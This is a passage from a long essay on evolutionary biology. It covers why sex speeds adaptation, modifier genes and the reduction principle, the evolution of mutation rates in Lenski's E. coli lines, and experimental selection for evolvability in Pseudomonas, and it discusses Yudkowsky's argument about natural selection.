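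In a genome of 10,000 digits, three-quarters of them correct, a random flip has a three in four chance of spoiling a correct digit and a one in four chance of repairing a wrong one. A child with *x* flips therefore has a net loss of *x*/2 correct digits on average. The flips also create variation among children, which selection can act on. Once this variation has built up over a few generations, keeping the better half raises the average by about √*x*. With mutation alone, the net gain per generation is therefore √*x* − *x*/2, which peaks at half a digit when each child gets one flip. With more flips, the extra damage outweighs the benefit of the extra variation.

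Two parents who each have the right digit at three-quarters of the places, independently of one another, differ at about 3,750 places. With recombination, the child has an even chance of getting the right digit at each of these. The child's total number of right digits therefore varies like the number of heads in 3,750 coin flips, with a standard deviation of about 31. Differences between families raise the standard deviation to about 34 across the population, and keeping the better half raises the average by 0.8 times that, or 27 digits. Shuffling doesn't spoil digits, so there is no average loss to subtract from this gain.

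| Share of digits already right | Gain per generation, mutation only | Gain per generation, recombination |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 1.3 digits | 31 digits |
| 75 per cent | 0.5 | 27 |
| 90 per cent | 0.3 | 19 |
| 99 per cent | 0.3 | 6 |

The gain from recombination grows with the square root of genome size, so a genome 100 times longer gains ten times as many correct digits per generation. The gain from mutation alone stays around one digit per generation, whatever the length. Starting with half the digits correct, the sexual population reaches a nearly perfect string of 10,000 digits in about 250 generations, while the asexual one needs about 10,000 generations.

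MacKay counts each correct digit as a bit, which differs slightly from the measure used so far because a random string already has half its digits right. But a perfect string of 10,000 digits counts as 10,000 bits by either measure, so the sexual population gains about 40 bits per generation on average while only half of its children die. That is far above the one-bit limit in Yudkowsky's post for the same death rate, but well within the bound from Hledík and colleagues, which would be thousands of bits for a population of a thousand.

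The model's assumptions strongly favour sex. Recombination can only combine digits already present in the population, so the population must start out varied and be large enough not to lose good digits by chance. Each digit passes to the child independently of its neighbours, whereas real chromosomes pass on long stretches of DNA intact. The better half always survives, so luck never affects the outcome of selection. Andrews and Salzberg generalised the model in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* to compare genetic algorithms with simpler search programs, but the model remains an idealisation.

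The most disputed assumption in MacKay's model is that the effects of the digits add up. *Evolution of resistance under alternative models of selective interference* reviews a large body of experiments on bacteria, fungi and viruses in which useful mutations help less if they come later. Some decline would appear even if the effects did add up, because the same gain is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Survival in the model depends only on rank, so diminishing returns change nothing as long as more correct digits still mean a higher rank. A more serious problem arises when a digit is right in one combination and wrong in another. Recombination then breaks up good combinations as readily as it makes them, and the square-root gain may vanish.

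Sex pools improvements only within a species. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) gives the example of foxes, which can't inherit venomous fangs from snakes.

### Experiments on sex and speed

Yeast is useful for testing these ideas because it can reproduce with or without sex. In 2005, Matthew Goddard, Charles Godfray and Austin Burt published a comparison of sexual yeast with an asexual strain, which they made by deleting two genes that yeast needs for normal recombination. Both strains formed spores when starved, so they went through the same stresses and differed mainly in whether their genes were shuffled. In a mild environment, where there was little to adapt to, sex made no measurable difference. In a harsher one, the growth rate of the sexual yeast rose by about 94 per cent over some 300 generations, against about 80 per cent for the asexual yeast.

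That advantage is real but modest, and it doesn't show whether clonal interference was the reason. *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* (2007) tested this more directly in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Bacteria don't mate as animals do, but a loop of DNA called a plasmid can carry genes between cells. The experiment compared lines with and without this exchange, at both low and high mutation rates. If recombination helps by ending competition between useful mutations, it should help most when useful mutations are common. The benefit was about three times as large at the high mutation rate.

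A mutation in the gene *spoT* illustrates the competition. It gave its carriers an advantage of about 9.4 per cent over the original strain. In lines without recombination, their advantage over bacteria living at the same time was much smaller, probably because those bacteria had useful mutations of their own.

In 2016, Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai tracked mutations in sexual and asexual yeast by sequencing the DNA of whole populations over about 1,000 generations. The sexual populations, which mated every 90 generations, adapted faster. In the asexual populations, groups of mutations rose and fell in frequency together, and some clearly harmful mutations spread to the whole population because they were in the same genome as a very beneficial one. In the sexual populations, recombination separated the beneficial mutations from the harmful ones, so they could spread on their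 own. This is the best evidence that sex speeds up adaptation for the reasons the theory gives.

Sex doesn't speed up adaptation under all conditions, even in yeast, where the evidence that it can is best. In a later experiment, in 2020, Jun-Yi Leu and colleagues, McDonald among them, used yeast with two copies of each gene, as in most animals, and kept changing its environment. They found no detectable difference in how fast the sexual and asexual populations adapted. Some of the mutations worked best when a cell had one mutated copy and one ordinary copy. An asexual cell can pass that pairing on unchanged, but sex splits it up in every round of mating.

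### The costs of sex

In a species whose males contribute only sperm, a female who reproduces asexually and has only daughters starts with a twofold advantage, because half of a sexual female's offspring are sons, who bear no young. Suppose one female in 1,000 switches to asexual reproduction and raises as many offspring as the others. Her descendants double their numbers relative to the rest in each generation, and outnumber them after about ten. The yeast experiments don't include this disadvantage of sex, because yeast has no males. In Goddard's experiment, the benefit of sex took 300 generations to reach 14 percentage points, which is tiny compared with a twofold loss in every generation.

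The disadvantage is smaller where fathers help raise the young. Competition among males for mates may also offset some of it. *Sexual selection for males with beneficial mutations* (2022) models a population in which females mate more often with males of high genetic quality, so a male with a good mutation can spread it much faster than a female could. This helped the population even when good mutations were 1,000 times rarer than harmful ones and had only 40 per cent of their effect.

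Sex has other disadvantages. Finding a mate takes time and energy, and mating can spread disease. Sex also breaks up combinations of genes that have worked well enough for an adult to survive and breed.

Biologists still disagree about why sex evolved and why it persists. The oldest modern explanation, from Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller in the 1930s, is that sex combines useful mutations, as in MacKay's model. Muller later added that asexual lines accumulate harmful mutations. Once the last mutation-free genome is lost by chance, an asexual population can't rebuild it, but a sexual one can by combining the undamaged parts of other genomes. Both explanations describe benefits that build up over many generations, and a trait doesn't spread just because it speeds up the search.

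According to the parasite hypothesis, sex brings a quicker benefit. Parasites adapt to the most common hosts, so parents gain by having offspring with rare combinations of genes. In 2011 Levi Morran and colleagues tested this with a small worm that can either fertilise itself or mate with males. When the worms and a deadly bacterium evolved together, mating became common and stayed common. When the researchers kept the bacterium from evolving, mating rose at first and then declined. Worms that could only fertilise themselves died out when exposed to the evolving bacterium. The result shows that parasites can keep sex going, though few species face a parasite as lethal as this one.

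None of these hypotheses easily explains why so many animals have sex every time they reproduce. In theory, a little recombination brings most of the gain in speed. In McDonald's experiment, yeast that mated only once in 90 generations adapted faster than asexual yeast.

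## Why do organisms not redesign natural selection?

Three separate reasons support Yudkowsky's idea that natural selection is a protected level, which organisms don't redesign. The first is logical, because no gene encodes the principle of natural selection and so no mutation can alter it. The second is causal, because what an animal acquires during its life mostly doesn't reach the genes it passes on. The third is selective, because a gene that would improve natural selection's search tends to disappear unless its own carriers benefit soon enough, which is also why sex is hard to explain.

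### A principle that no genome contains

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ in body or behaviour, these differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and the fitness of parents correlates with the fitness of their offspring. While all three hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the correlation could come from genes or from culture. The "individuals" could be anything from molecules to ecosystems, and they don't have to compete. If two strains of bacteria divide at different rates in more broth than they can use, the faster strain still becomes a larger and larger share of the total.

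Lewontin's simplest example is a test tube containing RNA, an enzyme that copies it, and raw materials. With an inhibitor in the tube, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If both started in equal numbers and supplies never ran out, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 40,000 to one after an hour, although no molecule in the tube contains an instruction to select. Another mutant copied faster when raw materials were scarce, possibly because it changed the shape of the copying enzyme. If so, the products of selection can affect the machinery that copies them even in a system this simple.

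Philosophers still argue about how to state the principle of natural selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) proposed two new formulations to replace Lewontin's. But any version will state what follows when a population meets certain conditions, and a mutation can't change what follows from those conditions any more than it can change arithmetic.

However, organisms can stop meeting the conditions for natural selection. A lineage that copied its DNA perfectly would eventually stop evolving, like the digit strings whose mutation rate fell to zero. Organisms can also change what natural selection acts on, as cells did when they made many molecules survive or perish together. Selection among the older units may then continue inside the new ones. In a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle multiplies faster than the normal one within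 each cell, but cells containing only the abnormal kind die.

Logical protection therefore never fails, but it covers very little. Genes affect the mutation rate, the amount of recombination and the mating system, so mutations can change all of these. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that asexual laboratory populations evolved mutation rates both higher and lower than they started with. Mutation rates also differ between people. *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans* (Saeidi, Sella and colleagues, 2026) analyses the seven human gene variants so far found to raise the rate of new mutations in children. One father with two copies of such a variant passed on about 6.5 times as many new mutations as expected.

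Yudkowsky treats sex as an exception to his rule, so the rule must cover the steps and settings of the search as well as Lewontin's principle. It is logically possible for organisms to change those steps and settings.

### From the body back to the genes

An animal's *germline* consists of its eggs or sperm and the cells that produce them. The rest of its body is the *soma*. In 1893 the German biologist August Weismann argued that hereditary information passes from the germline to the soma but never back. As *Environmentally Induced Epigenetic Transgenerational Inheritance and the Weismann Barrier* explains, Darwin had instead suggested that body cells release small particles that collect in the reproductive organs and carry acquired characteristics to the next generation. If Weismann is right, a mutation that sunlight causes in a skin cell can spread only within that person's skin.

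Biologists call this one-way rule the *Weismann barrier*, though *What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?* points out that they rarely define it. Many connect it with the *central dogma* of molecular biology, which says that cells use DNA sequences to build proteins but never use protein sequences to write DNA. *Energy, ageing, fidelity and sex*, for instance, treats the dogma as a foundation for the barrier. But the two rules block different things. The skin mutation is already in DNA, so only the separation between skin and germline keeps it from the children. A bacterium has no such separation, but it still can't turn a useful protein back into a gene.

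Even if changes in the body could alter the germline, that would not be enough to pass on most acquired traits. A blacksmith's arms grow stronger with work. For his children to inherit the change, some mechanism would have to convert it into the alterations to DNA that would make a child's arms develop that way. A skill stored in the connections between brain cells would be even harder to convert, and biologists know of no mechanism that does anything like this.

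The exceptions to causal protection differ in how much they pass on and how long it lasts. Most plants don't set germ cells aside early in life. Their flowers grow from cells at the tips of shoots, which also produce stems and leaves, so a mutation in a growing branch can end up in its seeds. These changes to DNA are permanent, but they are ordinary mutations, which arise regardless of what the plant needs. Inheriting them this way doesn't seem to make plants mutate unusually fast either. According to de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, plants and mushrooms have mutation rates per generation of the same order of magnitude as animals.

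Epigenetic inheritance passes on chemical marks that affect how cells use their genes without changing the DNA sequence. *Genetic control of non-genetic inheritance in mammals* claims that recent studies have broken Weismann's dogma, because changes in body mass, blood pressure and the handling of sugar can pass down two or more generations. But an effect that stops at the grandchildren needn't be inherited, because a pregnant rat's poor diet can affect both the fetus and the germ cells inside it that will later produce her grandchildren. Mammals also erase most of these marks between generations. If half survived each generation, only about one in a thousand would remain after ten, so they could hardly accumulate into a complicated design.

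The clearest exception comes from bacteria. Many have a defence system called CRISPR, which cuts a piece of DNA, typically about 30 letters long, from an invading virus and stores it in the bacterium's genome. The bacterium's descendants inherit this acquired trait and use the stored piece to recognise the virus. A random 30-letter sequence would match a given virus of 50,000 letters only about once in 10 trillion tries, so the bacterium gains roughly 43 bits in one step, compared with Kimura's estimate of 0.29 bits per generation for ordinary selection.

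CRISPR counts as a small change at the meta level, because it adds a new kind of move to the search. But it can only copy pieces of foreign DNA into a particular part of the genome, so it can't store a better way to digest sugar or a better version of CRISPR.

Causal protection explains why organisms don't pass most of their discoveries to their descendants' genes, but not why they don't change the search itself, because a germline mutation can alter a DNA repair gene without crossing any barrier. Animals have also existed for only about 0.6 billion of the 3.8 billion years since the first cells, so a barrier between an animal's body and its germline can't explain why meta-level changes were rare before animals evolved.

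### How a modifier gene gets its reward

A *modifier gene* mainly affects how variation arises or is passed on. *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci* (Altenberg, 2009) explains that such genes are unusual because they can change what an organism's offspring are like without changing how many it has. Theorists therefore usually study modifiers with no direct effect on fitness. Apart from chance, such a gene can become more common only if it tends to occur in the same individuals as good versions of other genes. Altenberg calls this *induced selection*, and other biologists call it second-order selection.

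Induced selection is usually weak. In *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection* (2022), Wagner points out that the ability to produce good mutations is only a propensity, and many organisms have less than one mutation per genome each time they reproduce. Most carriers of a modifier may therefore never experience the effect that would cause it to be selected.

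Modifiers do best in asexual populations, where the whole genome is inherited as a block. Suppose one bacterium in 1,000 is a *mutator*, a cell whose damaged DNA repair raises its mutation rate, here to 100 times the normal rate. Mutators then produce about 9 per cent of the population's useful mutations. If one of these mutations takes over the population, the damaged repair gene takes over with it, which biologists call *hitchhiking*. Although mutators also produce more harmful mutations, *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* explains that a single strongly beneficial mutation can carry the mutator through the population before many harmful ones have accumulated. But Wagner notes that selection usually acts against the mutator once the population has adapted to its surroundings.

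In sexual species, recombination separates a modifier gene from the mutations it causes. If a modifier causes a useful mutation on a different chromosome, a child that inherits both has an even chance of passing the mutation to any of its own children that get the modifier. The association between the two therefore halves in each generation, falling to about 3 per cent after five generations. Since a useful mutation can take thousands of generations to spread, the modifier misses almost all of the benefit.

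The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 2, so the modifier accompanies each unlinked mutation for two generations on average. More generally, if recombination separates two genes with probability *r* per generation, they stay together for an average of 1/*r* generations. If two genes are close together on a chromosome and have a 1 per cent chance of separating per generation, they would stay together for about 100 generations. A modifier therefore gets more of the reward if it affects its near neighbours than if it affects the whole genome.

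This estimate for humans uses figures from Saeidi and colleagues. A normal egg or sperm carries about 38 new mutations. Suppose a new gene variant doubles that number. About 3 of the 38 extra mutations will fall in the 8 per cent of the genome that is under strong selection, and each of these lowers fitness by about 0.05 per cent. The variant stays with each mutation for two generations on average, so its disadvantage is 3 × 0.05 × 2, or 0.3 per cent.

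Now suppose that the variant also gives one egg or sperm in 1,000 an extra mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent. This gives the variant an advantage of 0.002 per cent, which is 1/150 of its disadvantage. The rate of useful mutations is invented, but it would have to be 150 times higher to offset the disadvantage. Selection would remove this variant even if the extra mutations were good for the species in the long run.

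A modifier could instead help by making later mutations less harmful. According to Wagner, selection for this kind of robustness works only if the population size multiplied by the neutral mutation rate per genome exceeds one. Some viruses and microbes meet this condition, but many organisms with more complex cells don't.

### Selection for less variation

When a population is well adapted, selection on modifiers may reduce the variation that the search depends on. In 1972 the population geneticist Marc Feldman found, in a simple model with two genes, that selection favoured modifiers that reduced recombination. Researchers then found similar results for mutation and for migration between populations. *The Evolution of Dispersal in Random Environments* (2011) traces the name *reduction principle* to a paper from 1980. According to the principle, when selection and a source of variation are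 in balance, a new modifier spreads only if it reduces the variation.

Mutation is the simplest example. Suppose one new bacterium in ten carries a fresh harmful mutation. The mutation-free type loses a tenth of its offspring to mutation each generation, and at equilibrium its higher fitness just makes up for the loss. If a modifier halves the error rate, its mutation-free carriers lose only a twentieth. Relative to the rest of the population, their numbers grow by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 5.6 per cent per generation. A modifier that eliminated all errors would gain about 11 per cent, which is also the upper limit in Altenberg's analysis.

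A similar argument applies to recombination, because shuffling genes breaks up combinations that have done well under selection. In *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination* (2017), Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman proved the result for genes with any number of variants and any distance between the modifier and the genes it affects. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, in a large, randomly mating population in a constant environment, no rate of mutation, recombination or migration can beat the lowest possible one, which is typically zero.

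This goes further than Yudkowsky's claim that improvements to the search are rare. Under these conditions, selection would reduce the variation that later adaptation needs. It would also work against sex, even though sex can speed up adaptation when conditions change.

However, the conditions are restrictive, and sex does persist. A population that is still adapting isn't at equilibrium, and in a changing environment the best combination of genes today may be a poor one later. *Evolution in changing environments* (2014) models how the timing and randomness of such changes affect the stable rates of mutation, recombination and migration. The principle can also fail in a constant environment if a modifier controls only one of several processes that alter genes, which Altenberg calls *partial control*. For example, a modifier may control recombination but not mutation, and in some models selection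 then favours more recombination. One explanation for sex relies on this effect.

In Altenberg's 2009 model, the modifier can set a different mutation rate for each gene. Higher rates at some genes can then spread if lower rates at others make up for them. But the model has no recombination, so it can't show how often this would happen in a sexual species.

### Why the mutation rate isn't zero

If selection favours accurate copying, it should have made copying perfect by now. The American geneticist Alfred Sturtevant raised this problem in 1937 and wrote that "no answer seems possible at present", as *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* recounts. One possible answer is that checking and repairing DNA takes time and energy, so at some point further improvement would do the organism more harm than good.

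The biologist Michael Lynch proposed another answer, the *drift-barrier hypothesis*. *Genetic drift* is random change in how common a gene variant is, and it is stronger in small populations. Biologists measure its strength by the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. If a variant's disadvantage is much less than 1 divided by twice the effective population size, selection can't reliably remove it.

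For humans, Saeidi and colleagues use an effective size of 20,000, which puts the threshold at 0.0025 per cent. Given their other figures, a variant reaches that threshold if it adds about 0.3 mutations to the usual 38 in each egg or sperm. Selection has little effect on a variant that adds fewer. In a population 1,000 times larger, with everything else equal, selection could act on a variant that added only 0.0003. Copying should therefore be more accurate in species with larger populations. Recombination weakens selection against a mutator, because it soon separates the mutator from most of the harmful mutations it causes.

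Comparisons across distantly related organisms support this prediction. Single-celled organisms with complex cells and huge populations have mutation rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than those of vertebrates, according to de Manuel and colleagues. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found the same pattern in 14 species for mutations that add or remove pieces of DNA. The laboratory populations with changing mutation rates also provide some support, because those without one of their main repair systems evolved lower mutation rates by other means. This suggests that organisms have unused ways to copy DNA more accurately, which counts against a physical limit on accuracy, but using them could still reduce fitness more than the extra accuracy would raise it.

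The hypothesis fits the data less well within animals. Their generation times vary about a thousandfold, and long-lived animals tend to have smaller populations, but mutation rates per generation vary only about tenfold. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* suggests that if a repair fault adds mutations every year, a long-lived animal accumulates more of them before it breeds. The fault then reduces its fitness more, which could offset the weaker selection in a small population.

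The human mutators don't settle the matter either. Saeidi and colleagues found that selection against the extra mutations could by itself explain how common six of the seven mutators are. But those six are consistent with a wide range of assumptions, and the seventh, in a gene called *MUTYH*, is more common than their model predicts.

If Lynch is even partly right, selection protects only against changes that are large enough. Small changes that raise or lower the mutation rate can become established by chance, and most will probably make copying slightly less accurate, because there are more ways to damage a repair enzyme than to improve it. So the settings of natural selection do change, but nothing in this process makes them better for the search.

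### Yudkowsky's two generations

Yudkowsky's explanation relies mainly on selective protection. In "Life's Story Continues", reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he wrote that any meta-level improvement must also bring an ordinary fitness advantage "in, say, the next two generations", or it will go extinct.

He seems to have chosen the number loosely, since he wrote "say", but two generations is exactly how long a modifier in a sexual species stays with an unlinked mutation, on average. His rule is therefore close to what modifier theory implies for sexual species. It is too strict for asexual species, in which a mutator can remain rare for many generations and then spread with a single beneficial mutation. It also leaves out chance, which occasionally spreads even a modifier with no effect on fitness through a whole population. A safer version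 of the rule is that an improvement to the search spreads reliably only if its carriers receive enough of the benefit before recombination or chance separates them from it.

With that correction, his claim depends mostly on selective protection. It is the only one of the three that applies to heritable changes in the steps and settings of the search, in bacteria as well as in animals. But it is also a matter of degree, and it weakens when genes stay together for a long time, when the environment keeps changing, and when a modifier also helps its carriers directly. Wagner thinks mutations that raise both fitness and *evolvability* (the capacity to produce useful heritable variation) may not be rare, and he cites an experiment that found some in a fluorescent protein.

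Yudkowsky's second reason was that many possible improvements to evolution would be complicated. He compared them with the wheel, which he said had evolved on only three known occasions. Eyes are complicated too, but they can evolve in small steps because each slight improvement in vision helps the animal that has it. A complicated improvement to evolution would also need many steps, and each would have to spread even though most of its benefit went to distant descendants, many of whom would no longer carry the gene. This would explain why natural selection has stayed so simple while producing animals as elaborate as cats.

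## Can natural selection improve the variation it works on?

Mutation rates and the effects of mutations can both evolve, and in bacteria they evolve fast enough for biologists to watch. The longest record comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain, and they have since evolved for more than 73,000 generations in flasks with very little sugar. The researchers periodically freeze samples, so they can revive bacteria from an early generation and compare them with their descendants.

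### Mutators in Lenski's experiment

Six of the twelve populations became mutators, with single letters of DNA changing at roughly 100 times the ancestral rate. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, list the damaged repair genes and when each mutation appeared. Four of the populations had such a mutation by generation 7,250, a fifth acquired one at about generation 26,000, and the sixth at about generation 35,000.

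A single mutation can raise the mutation rate a hundredfold because bacteria rely on several stages to copy DNA accurately. In a lecture, Sniegowski (2017) gave approximate error rates for each stage. The enzyme that assembles the new strand makes about one mistake per 100,000 letters. Proofreading reduces this to one in 10 million, and a later round of repair reduces it to one in a billion. A mutation that disables the last stage returns the rate to one in 10 million.

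These bacteria never exchange genes, and Maddamsetti and Grant think that the mutators probably spread by hitchhiking on useful mutations. Shaver, Dombrowski and colleagues (2002), in *Fitness evolution and the rise of mutator alleles*, studied three laboratory populations of *E. coli* in which mutators took over too quickly for random genetic drift alone to explain.

Mutation rates later fell in several of Lenski's populations. In one of them, the repair gene *mutL* originally had three copies of the sequence TGGCGC in a row. A copying error added a fourth, which damaged the gene and made the bacteria mutators. Another error removed the extra copy, and bacteria with the repaired gene had taken over by generation 42,250. In another population, a mutation in the gene *mutT* raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Mutations in a second gene, *mutY*, later cut the rate by 40 to 60 per cent,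 which still left it at 60 to 90 times the ancestral rate. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (Wielgoss et al., 2012) says the rates fell because the bacteria had less room left to improve.

So selection can move the mutation rate in both directions, as it does in self-adaptive algorithms. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* (2017) describes a two-year experiment which suggests that raising the rate can matter a great deal. Twenty lines of *E. coli* were exposed to gradually rising concentrations of ethanol. Eight came to tolerate 7 per cent or more, while the other twelve repeatedly died out and never got past 6 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to higher mutation rates in the successful lines. Those rates fell quickly once the ethanol concentration stopped rising.

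Mutators also arise outside flasks. In *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* (2020), Ramiro, Durão and colleagues followed *E. coli* in the guts of mice and found strains with 1,000 times the normal mutation rate. These strains coexisted with ordinary ones for more than 1,000 generations. By then, some lineages carried only 4 new mutations and others more than 600.

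This adjustment is crude, however, because a broken repair gene raises the mutation rate across the whole genome, including in genes that already work well. In the experiments reported in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* (2018), a modest increase in the mutation rate helped populations adapt, but some of those with the highest rates adapted less and then evolved lower rates. A mutator spreads because of a useful mutation it has already produced, and nothing in this process selects mutation rates for how useful they will be later.

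### Less fit bacteria that won

Two lineages with the same mutation rate can still differ in how much their mutations benefit them. *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (Woods, Barrick and colleagues, 2011) reports such a difference in one of Lenski's populations. The researchers revived four clones from generation 500, when several types were competing. Two clones came from the type whose descendants would eventually take over, and two came from types that would die out.

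The eventual winners were about 6.3 per cent less fit than the eventual losers, and would have disappeared within about 350 generations if that gap had stayed the same. To test whether the winners had just been lucky, Woods and colleagues restarted evolution ten times from each clone and let the 40 new populations run for 883 generations. The winners' descendants ended up on average about 2.1 per cent fitter than the losers' descendants. Some individual match-ups went the other way, but the original result was clearly not just luck.

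A higher mutation rate can't explain the reversal, because the four sequenced descendants of the winning type had gained 16 mutations in total and the four of the losing type 15. The reversal was due partly to a gene called *topA*, which affects how tightly DNA coils. Both types had a mutation in it, at neighbouring positions in the protein. A mutation in another gene, *spoT*, greatly benefited bacteria with the winners' version of *topA* but did little or nothing for those with the losers' version. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 replays from winners and in none of the 20 from losers.

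Biologists call this *epistasis*, when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. The losers had improved faster at the start, but their version of *topA* prevented them from benefiting from a mutation in *spoT*, one of the best next steps. Since *spoT* changed in only 6 of the 20 winning replays, Woods and colleagues expect that other interactions also contributed.

This is a case of selection between lineages that differ in evolvability. But the *spoT* mutation was also highly beneficial in the ancestor, so the winners had kept a potential for improvement that the losers had lost. In this respect, selection prevented evolvability from declining but did not raise it above the ancestor's level.

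The outcome also depended on the size of the population. In a small one, the fitter type might have taken over before the other could catch up. In *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations* (2024), James Ferrare and Benjamin Good worked out the general theory, calculating the chance that a variant spreads if it changes the rate or the benefit of later mutations. When many useful mutations compete in an asexual population, selection can strongly favour a variant that makes later mutations more beneficial, even if the variant itself lowers fitness. But they found that a modest immediate advantage can be enough for an evolutionary dead end to take over, as nearly happened in Lenski's flask.

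### Selecting lineages for their ability to change

In Lenski's experiment, differences in evolvability arose by accident. Barnett, Meister and Rainey set out to select for evolvability in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). In an unshaken vial of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, some mutants overproduce cellulose, which holds them together in a mat at the surface. Mutants that live in the mat without making cellulose then have an advantage. But when these mutants start a new vial on their own, they soon use up the dissolved oxygen, and new mat-builders at the surface do better.

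The researchers started each vial from a single colony, so every switch between mat-builders and mutants that made no cellulose required a new mutation. A vial of mat-builders had six days to produce such mutants. The researchers then spread a sample on a plate, looked for colonies of the new type, and used one to start the next vial, which had three days to produce mat-builders again.

If a vial contained no detectable colony of the required type, its lineage went extinct and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it. This added *lineage selection*, in which whole lines of descent survive and multiply at different rates. Selection within a vial still favoured whichever cells grew best, but over many vials it favoured lineages that could reliably produce the next type.

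In a three-year experiment, Barnett and colleagues ran four groups of eight lineages each. In two groups, a lineage with a broken DNA repair gene replaced all the others. Genome-wide mutation rates in these groups had risen 300-fold and 350-fold. A third group died out at the 48th switch.

The remaining group completed 80 switches without any increase in its general mutation rate. At first, its lineages switched through mutations in many genes. The researchers identified 548 mutations in 84 genes. Some routes were dead ends, because a mutation that deletes part of a gene is very hard to undo. Later, most switches went through one regulatory gene, *pflu0185*, and most of those involved gaining or losing the same seven letters of DNA. As this became common, the proportion of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent. At these rates, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches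 in a row rises from about 5 to about 35 per cent.

### How the switch works

The regulatory gene contains the sequence GGTGCCCGGTG, in which GGTG occurs twice. While a cell copies this stretch, the new strand sometimes comes loose and reattaches at the wrong GGTG, an error called *slipped-strand mispairing*. If the strand slips backwards, the cell copies the seven letters GGTGCCC a second time.

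Cells read a gene three letters at a time. Seven extra letters shift the grouping of everything after them, so the cell can no longer make a working protein from the gene. The protein normally breaks down a signalling molecule that switches on cellulose production, so without it the molecule builds up and the cell becomes a mat-builder. If a later slip removes the extra copy, the gene works again and cellulose production stops. Gaining two more copies also repairs the gene, because 21 extra letters make seven groups of three.

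More copies in a row give the strands more places to mispair. The common ancestor of the final lineages had no extra copy, but the slip rate in this gene was already three times the original rate. One extra copy raised it another 150-fold, to about 450 times the original rate. With five extra copies, it was more than 10,000 times the original rate.

Before the early threefold rise, the lineage had accumulated 24 mutations in or near the gene, each of which had produced one of the required switches. Some weakened the protein, which turned cells into mat-builders. Others compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, which turned them back. After all 24, the cell was reading the gene 30 times as often as the ancestor did, and frequent reading makes DNA more prone to copying errors.

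Modifier genes tend to disappear before their benefits arrive, but this sequence of events avoids that problem. Each of the 24 mutations had an immediate benefit in the vial where it arose. The mutations affected the slip rate as a side effect, which prepared the gene for the repeats. The first extra copy also made its carriers mat-builders immediately, and they were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had become mat-builders through other mutations.

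In a stricter follow-up, Barnett and colleagues founded 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy, cut the population size 30-fold and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. In the first round, most lineages stopped making cellulose by losing the extra copy. All of these failed to switch back in the next round and died out. The lineages that persisted had stopped making cellulose by gaining copies. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

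I find no better evidence in this literature that selection can favour evolvability itself.

 Both kinds of lineage had reached the same state at the same time, and they differed mainly in how easily they could leave it.

The switch also helped other kinds of adaptation. Of 91 switches from mat-building that involved the seven-letter repeat, 19 came with another mutation elsewhere in the genome, compared with 10 of 167 switches by other routes. In one lineage, two of these mutations together raised the fitness of mat-builders by about 40 per cent. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cells that switch early have more time in the vial to improve in other ways.

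### Memory rather than foresight

Some disease-causing bacteria have similar repeats in genes that affect how they interact with their surroundings, at sites called *contingency loci*. These sites let a few cells in each generation differ from the rest, so some may survive when the host's immune system attacks the common type. A bacterium with ten such sites, each either on or off, could produce 1,024 combinations. Natural selection produced sites like this without help from experimenters.

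The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), a press release about the experiment, quotes Rainey as saying that evolution can gain what appears to be "foresight". The repeat is better described as memory, because it helps when the same two states keep being useful in turn, as they did in the experiment. It makes one particular change easy to undo, but it wouldn't help the switch to a third state that the gene doesn't control.

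The experimenters also supplied conditions that nature may rarely provide. They replaced every extinct lineage with a copy of a survivor, without which all four groups would have died out early. They started each vial from a single colony, so each lineage had to produce the next type afresh. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and think such strict selection between lineages is probably limited in nature. They regard disease-causing bacteria as an exception, because their populations repeatedly shrink to a few survivors and face similar immune defences.

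Even under these conditions, only one group in four evolved the local switch. The founding strains also already carried about nine mutations each from an earlier, similar experiment. Under the original rules, the lineages that built up extra copies kept returning to one copy. Their populations were large enough to produce the required mutants without an extreme slip rate, so there was little selection to maintain that rate.

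### The map from genes to traits

The mutation rate determines how often DNA changes, but whether a change is useful depends on what it does to the organism. Biologists call the relation between an organism's DNA and its traits the *genotype-phenotype map*. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg made this map central to the study of evolvability in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996). They started from the problem that random changes to an ordinary computer program nearly always break it, so mutation and selection can't improve it much. Whether mutation and selection can improve a design depends on how the design is encoded.

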